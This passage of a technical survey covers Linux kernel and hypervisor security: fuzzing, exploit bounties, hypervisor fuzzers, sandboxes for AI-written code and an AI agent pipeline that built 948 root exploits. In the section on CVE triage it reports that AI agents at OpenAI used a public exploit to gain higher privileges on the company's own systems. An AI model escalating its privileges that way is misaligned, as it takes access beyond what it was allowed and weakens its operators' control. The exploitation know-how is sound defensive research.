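Misleading reports matter because developers seem to use them to set priorities. In syzbot's records, Zou and colleagues found that use-after-free bugs took an average of 37 days to fix if the report showed a write and 63 if it showed a read. For out-of-bounds bugs, the averages were 29 and 89 days. Fixes can take much longer to reach products built on Linux. Linux developers fixed CVE-2019-2215, a use-after-free bug reported by syzbot, in 52 days, but the fix took more than a year to reach Android phones. Google recognized how serious the bug was only after attackers had begun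 to exploit it. The write-up *CVE-2023-52927* describes an exploit for Google's kernel bounty program that was developed from another "forgotten Syzkaller report".

### Google's bounty for working exploits

That program, called kernelCTF since 2023, pays researchers for exploits instead of bug reports. Google sets up Linux machines that each hold a secret "flag", and a researcher has to obtain the flag to prove that an exploit works.

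The rewards in Google's rules for the program reflect the difference between crashing a kernel and escalating privileges. The base reward for exploiting the latest long-term release of Linux is $21,337. Google adds $10,000 if the exploit succeeds in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if it works without user namespaces, and $20,000 if the bug was previously unknown. A bug with a public syzkaller report doesn't qualify as unknown.

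A team at Seoul National University received $92,337 for exploiting a flaw known as Bad Epoll, according to *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026). That equals the base reward, all three bonuses and the $21,000 the rules offer for an exploit that also works on Google's cloud version of the kernel without user namespaces. If the rates hadn't changed, that total means the exploit was reliable, needed no special settings and used a bug nobody had reported.

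Google (2023) reported that the program had paid out $1.8 million by June 2023. About $1 million of this was for flaws in io_uring, which were used in 60% of the previous year's submissions and in every one that got past Google's experimental defenses. Developers fix syzbot's findings in io_uring within days, but this evidently didn't make such new and fast-changing code safe. Google decided that only trusted components should use io_uring, and restricted it in its own products.

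Far fewer Linux kernel exploits are known than bugs. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 121 publicly documented exploits of the kernel since 2015, while developers have fixed nearly 7,000 bugs reported by syzbot alone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and LinuxSecurity's *Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2025* counts seven kernel flaws added to it that year. At least one of them, an out-of-bounds write in the packet filter, had been public since 2021.

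These small numbers could mean that few kernel bugs are exploitable. They could also mean that writing a kernel exploit takes so much skilled work that people attempt it for only a few bugs, and that attackers keep many of their successes secret. Until 2026 it was hard to tell which explanation mattered more, because nobody had the resources to try exploiting thousands of bugs.

### OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel

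In October 2026, OpenAI had AI agents search the kernel for flaws and try to exploit them. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports that the run produced validated local privilege escalations and draft patches for 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million in API credits. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI developed for security work.

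*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the stages of the pipeline. Scout agents searched the kernel's millions of lines of code for parts worth auditing. Analyst agents read those parts closely and flagged suspicious logic. Other agents then started virtual machines and tried to trigger each suspected bug. Exploit agents tried to use the confirmed bugs to gain root access. The pipeline also drafted patches for people to review.

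Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number left after each stage, from which the survival rates follow:

| Stage | Number | Share of the row above | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | | 100% |
| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% | 50.6% |
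| Distinct flaws with a root exploit | 948 | 81.1% | 41.1% |

The last step removed exploits that relied on variants of the same flaw. Dividing 948 by the 1,724 reproduced flaws gives a rate of 55%, which may be slightly too low because the 1,724 may also include variants. The agents also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks.

About three quarters of the suspected bugs were therefore real, and more than half of the real ones gave root access. The agents ran their exploits on a standard Linux distribution with its protections on, so an attacker could reach these flaws and do harm with them, which isn't true of most fuzzer crashes. An exploit is also an unusually clear oracle, because a test can check whether a process that started with ordinary rights gained root, whereas the danger of a crash may be a matter of opinion.

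The 55% doesn't apply to kernel bugs in general, because the scouts had picked code where a flaw would be valuable to an attacker. A random sample would include many bugs in rarely used drivers or in code that only an administrator can reach. SyzScope's 15% also came from a select group, since it covered only bugs whose first visible error looked minor, and Zou and colleagues stopped well short of building a working exploit.

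The average cost was $1,279 per exploitable flaw, including the work on candidates that came to nothing, or about $525 per candidate. These figures exclude the time of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its findings. Even so, the cost per flaw is a small fraction of kernelCTF's base reward. Hu, Ding and colleagues had collected 121 kernel exploits from more than a decade, and a single run produced almost eight times as many root exploits. Public exploits were evidently scarce before 2026 in large part because they were expensive to write.

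### Patches for the 948 flaws

Radar Digital reports that after ten days of running the system and analyzing its results, 61 of the 948 flaws (6%) had fixes in the kernel. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 545 (57%) had no visible fix or discussion yet. Kernel developers working independently of OpenAI made some of this progress.

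OpenAI sent maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious flaws, after people reviewed the findings. It is handling the rest with partners in a program it introduced in June in *Patch the Planet* (2026) and runs with the security company Trail of Bits. Engineers in the program check AI findings before passing them to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software.

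This review is necessary because a draft patch may not fix the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behavior. Few patches met this standard. Some blocked only part of the vulnerable code, and others passed the tests without fixing the cause. OpenAI's October model was newer, and the 948 flaws are probably easier on average than the six in that study, but a maintainer still has to check each patch for the same problems.

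### How results changed with stronger models

AI systems have quickly become much better at this work. In 2025, a single find was still notable enough for a whole article. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server with OpenAI's o3. Heelan thought o3 had a reasonable chance of solving a problem, or helping to solve it, if the relevant code was under 10,000 lines.

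OpenAI had run an earlier search of the kernel in July 2026 with its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which found and exploited 166 distinct privilege escalations for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run found 5.7 times as many at less than half the cost per flaw, even though developers had three more months to fix bugs. OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. October's budget was also more than twice July's, but that explains only part of the increase. At July's cost per flaw, it would have paid for about 390 flaws, and probably fewer, since the easiest ones tend to be found first.

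Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and AI models developed the second later. Anthropic's security team wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was good at finding vulnerabilities but had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits on its own. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, often succeeded on the same kind of test.

*ExploitGym*, a 2026 benchmark, measures exploitation separately by giving a model a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it. Its Linux kernel tasks come from kernelCTF submissions and from serious memory errors and data races that syzbot reported. Across all tasks, including those on other software, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Common defenses lowered the success rates, but not to zero. An old fuzzer report with a reproducer can therefore be a useful starting point for an attacker with a capable model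 if the target still runs an unpatched kernel.

### Why a decade of fuzzing missed them

Some of the 948 flaws must be recent, since developers keep adding code to the kernel. Fuzzers may also have found some of the older ones but reported them as warnings that looked harmless and stayed in syzbot's backlog. But OpenAI's system also searched code that syzkaller had been testing since 2015, and fuzzing has at least three weaknesses that affect code-reading models less.

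The most familiar obstacle is missing descriptions of the input the kernel expects, which kept syzkaller from reaching many old bugs for years. A model can infer that input from the kernel's code, and it can find a missing check without running the code.

Some bugs also appear only in states that random mutation rarely produces. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found one such bug with the coding agent Claude Code, in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network (*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*). When the server refuses a client's request to lock a file, it keeps a copy of its reply in case the client asks again. The buffer for this copy holds 112 bytes, but the reply can include the lock owner's name, which can be up to 1,024 bytes long (AI Beat, 2026). The mistake entered the kernel in March 2003.

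KASAN would very probably have reported this overflow if a fuzzer had triggered it. But triggering it requires two cooperating clients, a conflict between their requests and an unusually long name. Coverage feedback helps little with finding a long enough name, because the same code can handle both short and long names. Someone reading the code could find the overflow just by comparing the buffer's size with the longest name the protocol allows.

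The third weakness is the lack of an oracle. Copy Fail, a flaw made public in 2026, is probably an example. Voss traces it to three changes in the kernel's encryption code, from 2011, 2015 and 2017, each reasonable by itself. Together they allowed a four-byte write intended for temporary storage to land in the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of recently read files. The memory was allocated and the kernel was allowed to write to it, so a sanitizer that looks for invalid accesses would not report an error. To catch the flaw, a fuzzer would need a rule such as "a program must not be able to change a file that it may only read", and a way to check it after every test.

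The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"* reports that the security tool Xint Code found the flaw after using a language model to analyze the kernel for about an hour. The resulting exploit worked reliably on many Linux distributions. A fuzzer could have called the same functions for years without revealing the flaw.

Fuzzing is still useful because each test takes little computing time, doesn't depend on a model's understanding of the code, and can trigger interactions that no reader of the code would think of. But syzbot's success at catching new bugs quickly was weak evidence about the bugs it couldn't reach. There turned out to be hundreds of those, or at least hundreds that nobody had recognized as dangerous.

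### 481 vulnerabilities without an emergency

Alsawaf, who works on the kernel team at the Linux distributor CIQ, reviewed all 481 kernel CVEs published between July 1 and July 23, 2026, and found that none justified an emergency patch across the industry. OpenAI published its much more alarming results a few months later.

Alsawaf also used language models, specifically several versions of Anthropic's Claude. A cheap model screened 481 CVEs by their descriptions and other metadata, leaving 267. It then read the code change that fixed each of these and narrowed them to 63. A stronger model analyzed how an attacker might exploit those and kept 27. Alsawaf then used a further pass to try to refute each remaining finding. The final report lists nine serious flaws, or 1.9% of the 481 CVEs. The triage cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE.

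All nine need particular circumstances. One requires an old model of Intel network card in an uncommon mode and an attacker on the same local network. Two concern AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines, and one of these allows a guest to attack its host. Another requires the victim to read files over a malicious or compromised connection to a file server. The remaining five affect only machines that use certain storage, file-sharing or network encryption features. Alsawaf considers the fix urgent for anyone who runs one of those setups.

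Most of the others were much less serious. Some only produced a false warning, and many required specific hardware or affected only very recent kernels. A few were real memory errors that an ordinary user could reach on a default system, including use-after-free bugs in the code for network bridges and communication with virtual machines. Alsawaf ranked these lower because the analysis found no route to full root access.

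This result is compatible with OpenAI's largely because the two projects looked at different bugs. Linux developers assign CVEs to almost any fix that might affect security, usually only after the fix exists. Alsawaf therefore examined a broad set of known bugs, while OpenAI's agents searched selected code for bugs that were still present. Even in a month when few CVEs describe dangerous bugs, the kernel can contain many dangerous flaws that have no CVE yet. OpenAI's earlier run exploited 166 kernel flaws in the same month as Alsawaf's review.

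Alsawaf also used a different threshold, asking what the whole industry needed to patch immediately. Few flaws meet that standard, even if many would matter to a company that relies on the kernel to separate its customers. A local privilege escalation is useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. On a server where only trusted staff can do that, an administrator can often wait for the next regular update, but on a machine that runs containers for strangers, an attacker has this access from the start.

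These differences may not account for the whole gap. Alsawaf's triage judged exploitability by reading code and dropped 214 CVEs without examining their fixes, whereas OpenAI's agents tried to build the exploits. Trying to build an exploit can reveal possibilities that an analyst would rule out. In a sample of 166 exploits from the October run, OpenAI identified at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted. Alsawaf also warns that a single pass by a model is unreliable. Later checks overturned two privilege-escalation ratings from earlier ones, but there was no equally thorough check for privilege escalations that the triage had missed.

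At least one of the CVEs that the triage set aside was exploitable. The triage dismissed CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the kernel's IPv6 networking code, on the grounds that developers had already fixed it and that older kernels were not affected. But according to SecurityWeek, four days before Alsawaf posted the review, AI agents at OpenAI used a public exploit for that flaw to gain higher privileges on the company's systems. The machine they were running on had not yet received the fix.

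Applying OpenAI's exploit stage to the same 481 CVEs would show how many others the triage underrated. The 948 flaws from the October run, each with a working root exploit, will add to the workload of the people who do such triage. At July's rate of about 21 kernel CVEs a day, 948 flaws equal roughly six weeks of new entries.

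## Fuzzing the virtual devices and core of hypervisors

Cloud customers install their own operating systems in their virtual machines, so they control the guest's kernel without needing a root exploit. People who test hypervisors therefore assume that the attacker can run any code in the guest, including in its kernel, and look for ways such code could crash, read or take over the host.

### How a guest reaches host code

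Most guest instructions run directly on the processor. When the guest does something that the hypervisor has to handle, the processor performs a VM exit, which stops the guest, records the reason and switches to the hypervisor.

Accessing device registers is a common cause of VM exits. Bulekov, Liu and colleagues explain in *HYPERPILL* that memory-mapped I/O sets aside some of the guest's memory addresses for these registers, so that reading or writing one of these addresses causes a VM exit. Port I/O works similarly but has its own instructions and a separate, much smaller address range. Timers and serial ports often use it.

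Neither is suited to moving large amounts of data, so devices use direct memory access (DMA) for that. The guest gives the device memory addresses, and the device then reads and writes the guest's memory at those addresses by itself. When the device is virtual, host code does this reading and writing.

A guest can also make a hypercall, using an instruction that transfers control directly to the hypervisor. Each hypervisor has its own hypercalls and rules for passing arguments. *HyperMirage* (Andreas, Specht and Momeu, 2026) reports that Xen, an open-source hypervisor used in many clouds, supports 21 hypercalls, while KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, supports five.

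Finally, the hypervisor has to emulate some processor instructions, such as those that query the processor's features or change its control registers. Intel defines 76 reasons for a VM exit, and most of them concern the processor rather than devices.

### One write to a disk controller

Suppose a guest reads a file through AHCI, a common type of disk controller, on a Linux host where KVM runs the virtual machine and QEMU emulates its devices.

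1. The guest's disk driver writes a description of the command into ordinary guest memory. The description states which sectors to read and lists the addresses of the buffers that should receive the data. No host code has run yet.
2. The driver sets a bit in one of the controller's registers by writing to a memory address. The hypervisor keeps a second set of page tables that map the guest's addresses to real memory, and these contain no memory for the register's address. The processor therefore triggers a VM exit and records the address.
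3. KVM decodes the guest's instruction to find out what value it was writing. KVM does not emulate disk controllers, so it passes the address and the value to QEMU.
4. QEMU looks up which device owns the address and calls its AHCI code. That code notices the new bit, reads the description from guest memory by DMA and follows the addresses in it.
5. QEMU reads the sectors from the file that serves as the guest's disk, copies them into the guest's buffers and sends the guest an interrupt.

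The guest controls every value that QEMU reads in the fourth step. A guest with several virtual processors can also change a value after QEMU has checked it. An attacker who exploits a mistake in this step gets out of the virtual machine, but only into the QEMU process, which the administrator may have confined. A mistake in the third step is potentially worse because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

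### An unused floppy drive

In 2015, Jason Geffner of CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller. The controller collected the bytes of each command in a 512-byte buffer and was supposed to return to the start of the buffer when the command finished. After two of the commands, it did not return immediately, so a guest could keep sending bytes and write past the end of the buffer into the host process's memory. The fix forces every access to stay inside the buffer.

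The flaw had been in QEMU's virtual floppy controller since 2004. Xen and KVM both relied on QEMU's device code. Hardly any cloud customer in 2015 needed a floppy drive, but many virtualization products added one to new virtual machines by default. On some systems the controller remained active even if an administrator had disabled the drive. A device adds to the attack surface whenever the guest can send it input, whether or not anyone uses it. Firecracker reduces this surface by offering only a handful of devices.

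A single device's settings also affect which of its code a fuzzer can reach. Bulekov and colleagues note that QEMU's virtual graphics card, virtio-gpu, has 44 configuration options and that some of its code can run only under particular settings. Fuzzing one configuration gives no evidence about code that runs only under another.

### Finding inputs that devices accept

If a fuzzer writes random values to random addresses, most of the writes reach no device. Even a write to a real device register often does nothing unless other registers and some data in memory also hold suitable values. Researchers have developed several fuzzers to deal with these difficulties.

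VDF (2017) logged the traffic between a guest and its virtual devices and gave the logs to AFL as starting inputs, according to *NecoFuzz* (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2026). The logs supply valid addresses and plausible values, so nobody has to write them by hand. However, they come from ordinary drivers, which use only part of a device and use it correctly.

Booting a full operating system to send a few register writes is slow. Hyper-Cube (2020) therefore used a tiny custom operating system in the guest that only interprets the fuzzer's bytes as a list of device operations. It ran tests very quickly but didn't use coverage feedback.

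Devices, like kernels, carry state over from one test to the next, so Nyx (2021) restores a snapshot of the whole virtual machine after each test. It also uses coverage feedback and handwritten descriptions of a device's input format, similar to syzkaller's descriptions of system calls.

DMA poses a different problem because the data often contains pointers to more data. A network card, for instance, may read a ring of entries that each contain the address of a buffer. To prepare this in advance, a fuzzer would have to know the layout and guess which addresses the device will read. V-Shuttle (2021) and Morphuzz (2022) avoid this by changing the functions that QEMU's devices use to read guest memory. When a device reads data, the fuzzer supplies it then, and if the device interprets part of it as an address and reads from there, the fuzzer supplies more.

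ViDeZZo (2023) generates its messages using annotations of the dependencies within and between them. For example, one register may have to hold the length of the data at an address stored in another, or a device may ignore a command until the guest has enabled the device. Truman (2025) gets similar information from the drivers in guest operating systems, whose code already shows the order in which a device needs its input.

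These gains come with drawbacks. Bulekov and colleagues compared ViDeZZo and Morphuzz with their own fuzzer, HyperPill, on up to 12 QEMU devices. ViDeZZo averaged about 200 tests a second, compared with 25 for Morphuzz and 33 for HyperPill, mainly because it doesn't reset the device between tests. It found four of five known flaws faster than HyperPill but did not find the fifth within 24 hours, while the other two fuzzers found all five. Without a reset, a bug that the fuzzer keeps triggering can also block further progress until someone fixes it.

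### Hypervisors without source code

V-Shuttle, Morphuzz and ViDeZZo all require changes to the hypervisor's source code. Outsiders can't make such changes to Microsoft's Hyper-V or Apple's Virtualization Framework, and both had been fuzzed much less thoroughly than QEMU.

HyperPill relies on the fact that these hypervisors all use the same processor features to run virtual machines, and so must describe each machine to the processor in a format that Intel defines. It takes a snapshot of a complete system with its hypervisor and loads it into an emulator, a program that imitates the processor in software. HyperPill uses the processor's control structures to identify which addresses belong to devices and which memory belongs to the guest. The emulator intercepts every memory access during a test, and when the hypervisor reads from the guest's memory, HyperPill fills in just those bytes with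 fuzzing data.

To determine how hypercalls work, HyperPill puts random numbers in the registers. If one of those numbers later appears in a comparison, the register it came from probably matters, so the fuzzer starts mutating that register. In this way HyperPill identified the register Hyper-V uses for the hypercall number and found a hypercall that let a guest trigger a denial of service.

Watching individual reads also helped with QEMU, even though its source code is public. One heap overflow in the virtual disk controller virtio-scsi depended on 12 DMA reads totaling 278 bytes. A fuzzer that intercepts QEMU's own functions would have had to fill several thousand bytes, most of which the device never read. HyperPill was also the only one of the three fuzzers to reach the AHCI function that carries out queued disk commands, because a fuzzer must first get through code that looks up entries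 in a large table in guest memory.

HyperPill covered more code than the other two fuzzers on 10 of the 12 devices, although for one of these there was no other fuzzer to compare it with. It found 26 new bugs: 11 in QEMU, 9 in Hyper-V and 6 in Apple's framework. QEMU had been fuzzed continuously with Morphuzz since 2020, so its 11 bugs had either been missed or been introduced after that fuzzing began.

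### The virtual processor and nested virtualization

HyperPill's tests of memory-mapped I/O all used variations of a single instruction, which was enough to reach the devices. But a guest can use many instructions to access a device, and the hypervisor has to decode and emulate each one. Andreas and colleagues developed HyperMirage to test this decoding and emulation, along with other parts of the virtual processor.

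Producing a guest that triggers a particular VM exit can take a lot of work. HyperMirage skips this by writing its data directly into the places the hypervisor reads after an exit, such as the guest's registers and memory and the processor's record of the exit. The hypervisor then handles an event that never took place. This is fast, but it can create situations that no real guest could cause. In 24-hour tests of Xen, 13 of 18 distinct crashes were false alarms of this kind, and the researchers needed about three hours to sort out the ones that weren't obvious.

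HyperMirage can test assumptions that the hypervisor's developers may not have noticed. For instance, Xen's code relied on the upper halves of a guest's 64-bit registers being zero when the guest makes a hypercall in 32-bit mode. Intel's manual doesn't guarantee this, and the processors the researchers tested kept old values there, which a guest could use to crash the entire host.

Earlier fuzzers left a smaller gap than their count of covered exit reasons suggests. They had covered the interfaces for only 8 of Intel's 76 exit reasons, but about 88% of the coverage that HyperMirage achieved in Xen, and 81% in KVM, came from interfaces they had also targeted. Some of the other interfaces need very little code.

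Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs a hypervisor and virtual machines of its own, is one of the more complicated interfaces. Cloud providers have offered it since 2017. Current processors directly support only one level of hypervisor, so the host's hypervisor has to imitate the processor's virtualization features in software. The guest fills in a control structure for each of its virtual machines. The host must check this structure, combine it with its own settings and give the result to the real processor, and an error it misses could give the guest access to the host.

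Ishii and colleagues built NecoFuzz to test this code. On Intel processors, the structure has 165 fields and 8,000 bits, and many rules govern which values can go together. In 10,000 trials, random structures differed from their corrected versions by an average of 493 bits, so a random one would almost never be valid. The host rejects such structures early, so they test little of the code. NecoFuzz therefore corrects a random structure until it follows the rules, then flips a few bits in one to three fields. The result is nearly valid, so it gets further into the checking code. Because some of Intel's rules are undocumented, NecoFuzz also runs its structures on the real processor and adjusts its own rules if the results don't match them.

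After 48 hours, NecoFuzz had covered 84.7% of KVM's code specific to nested virtualization on Intel processors, and syzkaller 61.4%. On AMD processors the figures were 74.2% and 7.0%, but syzkaller had no test code written for AMD. Turning coverage feedback on or off changed NecoFuzz's results by only about three percentage points, presumably because the correction step often turns slightly different inputs into the same structure.

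One of the flaws it found came from a difference between Intel's manual and the processor. The manual requires a certain paging bit to be on in 64-bit mode, but if the bit is off, the processor behaves as if it were on. KVM treated the bit as off, managed the guest's page tables incorrectly and wrote outside an array. The flaw affected only hosts that had enabled nested virtualization and disabled the usual hardware support for a second set of page tables.

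### SYZOS

Syzkaller originally tested KVM mainly from the host's side, through the system calls that create and configure virtual machines. The guest ran either fixed pieces of machine code, which always did the same thing, or instructions that syzkaller mutated byte by byte, usually breaking them. *SYZOS* (Potapenko, 2025) describes a replacement developed at Google.

SYZOS is a small, fixed library that runs inside the guest and carries out a list of commands. A command might write to a port, change a control register, install an interrupt handler or start a nested virtual machine. Syzkaller can mutate the list and the commands' arguments without damaging the code that carries them out, much as Hyper-Cube could with its interpreter. The guest can also hand control back to the host between commands, so syzkaller can precisely time changes on the host, such as removing part of the guest's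 memory.

The team also made more than 50 changes to syzkaller's descriptions of KVM's system calls, which developers had rarely updated since 2019. On dedicated machines with the old guest code turned off, coverage of the KVM code specific to each manufacturer doubled, to 58% for Intel and 54% for AMD. On syzbot's regular machines, coverage rose by only 7–12% for x86 and 5% for Arm. In 2025, syzbot reported nine bugs with reproducers that used SYZOS.

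### How many bugs corrupted host memory

| Fuzzer | Targets | Test runs | New bugs | CVEs | Memory errors outside the guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPill | QEMU, Hyper-V, Apple's framework | 24 hours on 8 cores per QEMU device or closed hypervisor | 26 | none listed | 15 |
| HyperMirage | Xen, KVM | mostly 24 hours, one of two weeks | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| NecoFuzz | KVM, Xen, VirtualBox | 48 hours on KVM, 24 on Xen | 6 | 2 | 2 |
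| SYZOS | KVM | continuous | 9 | none listed | not stated |

Excluding SYZOS, 17 of the 43 bugs were memory errors outside the guest, judging by the researchers' descriptions. Six of these clearly corrupted memory: two out-of-bounds writes in Apple's framework, an out-of-bounds write and a case of heap corruption in Hyper-V, and one NecoFuzz bug each in KVM and Xen. The other 11 have labels such as "heap overflow" or "out-of-bounds access", which can also describe errors that only read memory.

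Most of the remaining bugs let a guest cause a crash or hang, or violated one of the hypervisor's internal checks. A guest that crashes its own QEMU process mostly harms itself, but one of NecoFuzz's Xen bugs made the whole host unresponsive.

The zero for HyperMirage results partly from how it detects errors. Xen has no equivalent of KASAN, so an out-of-bounds access there goes unnoticed unless it causes a processor exception or fails a check. For closed hypervisors, HyperPill also had to rely on crude signs such as page faults. When Ishii and colleagues tried to reproduce several known flaws in nested virtualization, their sanitizers didn't detect some of them. As with Copy Fail, a guest may be able to gain privileges without any invalid memory access. Few hypervisors have a proof of correctness, which would not depend on detecting such errors during tests.

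### Google's prizes for escaping KVM

Google's kvmCTF program, like kernelCTF, pays researchers who capture a secret flag. Under the rules in Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), a participant books time on a guest that runs alone on a physical server and tries to attack the host through a previously unknown flaw in KVM. Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor* points out that flaws in QEMU don't count. Most of the device bugs that fuzzers find would therefore earn no reward.

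| Result | Prize |
|---|---|
| Full escape | $250,000 |
| Write to any host memory address | $100,000 |
| Read from any host memory address | $50,000 |
| Write at a limited distance from some object | $50,000 |
| Crash or other denial of service | $20,000 |
| Read at a limited distance from some object | $10,000 |

Participants can choose a host with KASAN enabled, where a KASAN error is enough proof for some lesser results. The top prize is almost 12 times kernelCTF's base reward and more than 12 times what Google pays for a crash in this program. Google evidently expected KVM escapes to be much rarer or harder than root exploits on Linux.

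Two years after kvmCTF launched, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported on a flaw called Januscape. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* says that Kim, who found the flaw, had used it in kvmCTF. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* explains that the public demonstration only crashes the host, but the size of the payment implies that Google accepted a full escape.

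The flaw had been in KVM for 16 years and affects nested virtualization on both Intel and AMD processors. KVM sometimes keeps combined page tables, called shadow page tables, for a nested guest and reuses them to save time. Before reusing a table, it checked that the table was for the right part of memory, but not that it had been built for the same purpose. The fix adds one line for the second check, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. Administrators have to install it on the host, because updating the guest doesn't help.

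NecoFuzz's 84.7% coverage figure doesn't include all the code that a nested guest can reach. Ishii and colleagues measured only the files devoted to nested virtualization. They left out the file that manages shadow page tables because it also serves ordinary guests, but that file contained the Januscape flaw. Their choice was reasonable for comparing fuzzers.

No attacks using Januscape were known when it became public, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. A few weeks earlier, Antipov (2026), in *Арендовал виртуалку*, had reported on ITScape, another Linux kernel flaw that could give a guest root access to its host and had gone unnoticed for two years. Januscape can also be used for local privilege escalation, because some Linux distributions, including Red Hat's, let every user create virtual machines through KVM. Linux Pro Magazine warns that a user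 on such a system could exploit the flaw to become root without renting a virtual machine.

### When the guest distrusts the host

So far the guest has been the attacker. Some customers also want protection from the cloud provider, or anyone who breaks into its systems. AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it. Such a guest is called a confidential virtual machine.

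The host still provides the guest's disk, network card and other devices, so the guest's drivers become part of the attack surface. Many of these drivers were written for physical hardware, or for a hypervisor that already had full control of the guest. Their developers had little reason to check whether a network card had reported a false packet length.

*VIA* (Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues, 2021) tested how well Linux drivers would cope with a hostile host. Its fuzzer, also called VIA, runs the driver and the parts of the Linux kernel it needs inside an ordinary program. VIA supplies fuzzing data whenever the driver reads from its device, and skips the pauses that drivers make to give real hardware time to respond. On average, it ran about 2,700 times as many tests per second as Agamotto, an earlier fuzzer that used a full virtual machine.

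The researchers tested 22 drivers, 19 for QEMU's virtual devices and 3 for devices in Google's confidential virtual machines. They found 50 cases of missing checks in 20 of the drivers. Twenty-seven of these cases could leak or corrupt the guest's memory, or help an attacker do so. The other 23 mostly allowed crashes or hangs, which matter less here because a host can always switch off its guests, and neither SEV nor TDX guarantees that a guest will keep running.

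One serious flaw was in code shared by all of Linux's virtio drivers, the standard drivers for virtual devices. The host can't access the guest's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through an unencrypted area, and the guest then copies the data into encrypted memory. The host could change the recorded length of the data, and the guest didn't check the length before copying, so the copy could overwrite other encrypted memory.

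To show that such flaws could be exploited, the researchers built three attacks that corrupted memory or ran code inside a guest protected by SEV-ES, a version of AMD's technology. They turned off the random placement of kernel memory for these tests, but they argue that a malicious host could use leaked addresses to get around this defense.

By publication, developers had fixed or were fixing nine of the bugs. Some patches corrected simple mistakes, such as a wrong return code. Others moved pointers, lengths and similar control data to memory the host can't change, which also protects against a host that alters a value after the guest has checked it.

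Unused code also matters when the host attacks the guest. A malicious host can attach any virtual device that the guest's kernel supports, even one the customer never asked for, and the guest will load its driver. To reduce this attack surface, a customer has to remove unneeded drivers from the guest, just as a cloud provider worried about another VENOM has to remove unneeded devices from the host.

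## Firecracker and the 2026 PwnEscape flaw

Firecracker, Amazon's microVM monitor, gives a guest a disk, a network card and a few other simple devices, but nothing like the floppy controller that contained the VENOM flaw. Cloud companies use it to run code they assume is hostile, including programs written by AI agents. In 2026 a researcher escaped from a Firecracker guest and gained root access on the host by exploiting a flaw in code outside Firecracker.

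### How Firecracker confines itself

Like QEMU, Firecracker runs as an ordinary host process and relies on KVM. Amazon wrote it in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and added two more layers of defense in case an attacker takes over the process anyway.

One is a filter on host system calls. The process gives the kernel a list of the calls it needs, and the kernel then blocks all others.

The other is the jailer, a program that starts as root and prepares a confined environment. A security blog post, antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026), describes how the jailer sets up a separate file tree, a restricted view of the system, resource limits and an unprivileged user ID. It then drops its privileges and becomes the Firecracker process, so no privileged helper keeps running beside the virtual machine. An attacker who took over Firecracker through a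 device bug could open few files and make few system calls, and would probably need a second flaw, this one in the host's kernel, to get further.

A mistake in the jailer can be serious because the jailer has root privileges during setup. antiTree describes one that affected only 64-bit Arm processors, which Amazon fixed in 2026. The jailer wrote a file inside the jail and then changed the file's owner without checking that the path led to the expected file. A link planted at that path could have redirected both steps to another file.

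### gVisor and plain containers

gVisor, developed at Google, isolates code without a virtual machine. It puts a program called the Sentry between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel. The Sentry is a kernel in its own right, written in Go, but it runs as an ordinary process. It intercepts the sandboxed program's system calls and carries out most of them itself, calling the host's kernel only when it has to. It doesn't offer some calls at all, including those for io_uring, so programs that depend on them may not work.

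A plain container has no such intermediary.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code, all with default settings on the same type of server. It assumes one operator running hostile code on its own machines, so it doesn't cover attacks between customers. E2B's product represents Firecracker, and Daytona's represents containers. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's default filter, so an ordinary Docker container should do better than the last column suggests.

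| | Firecracker (E2B) | gVisor | Container (Daytona) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host system calls the filter allows | 55 | 84 | no filter |
| Different host calls made in the heavier test | 13 | 41 | 62 |
| Exploit-prone kernel features within reach, of 14 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Probes that revealed details of the host, of 28 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Flaws published in the isolation software, May 2024 to May 2026 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
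| Flaws among these that allow or might allow an escape | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Public fuzzing | none | continuous | two narrow targets |

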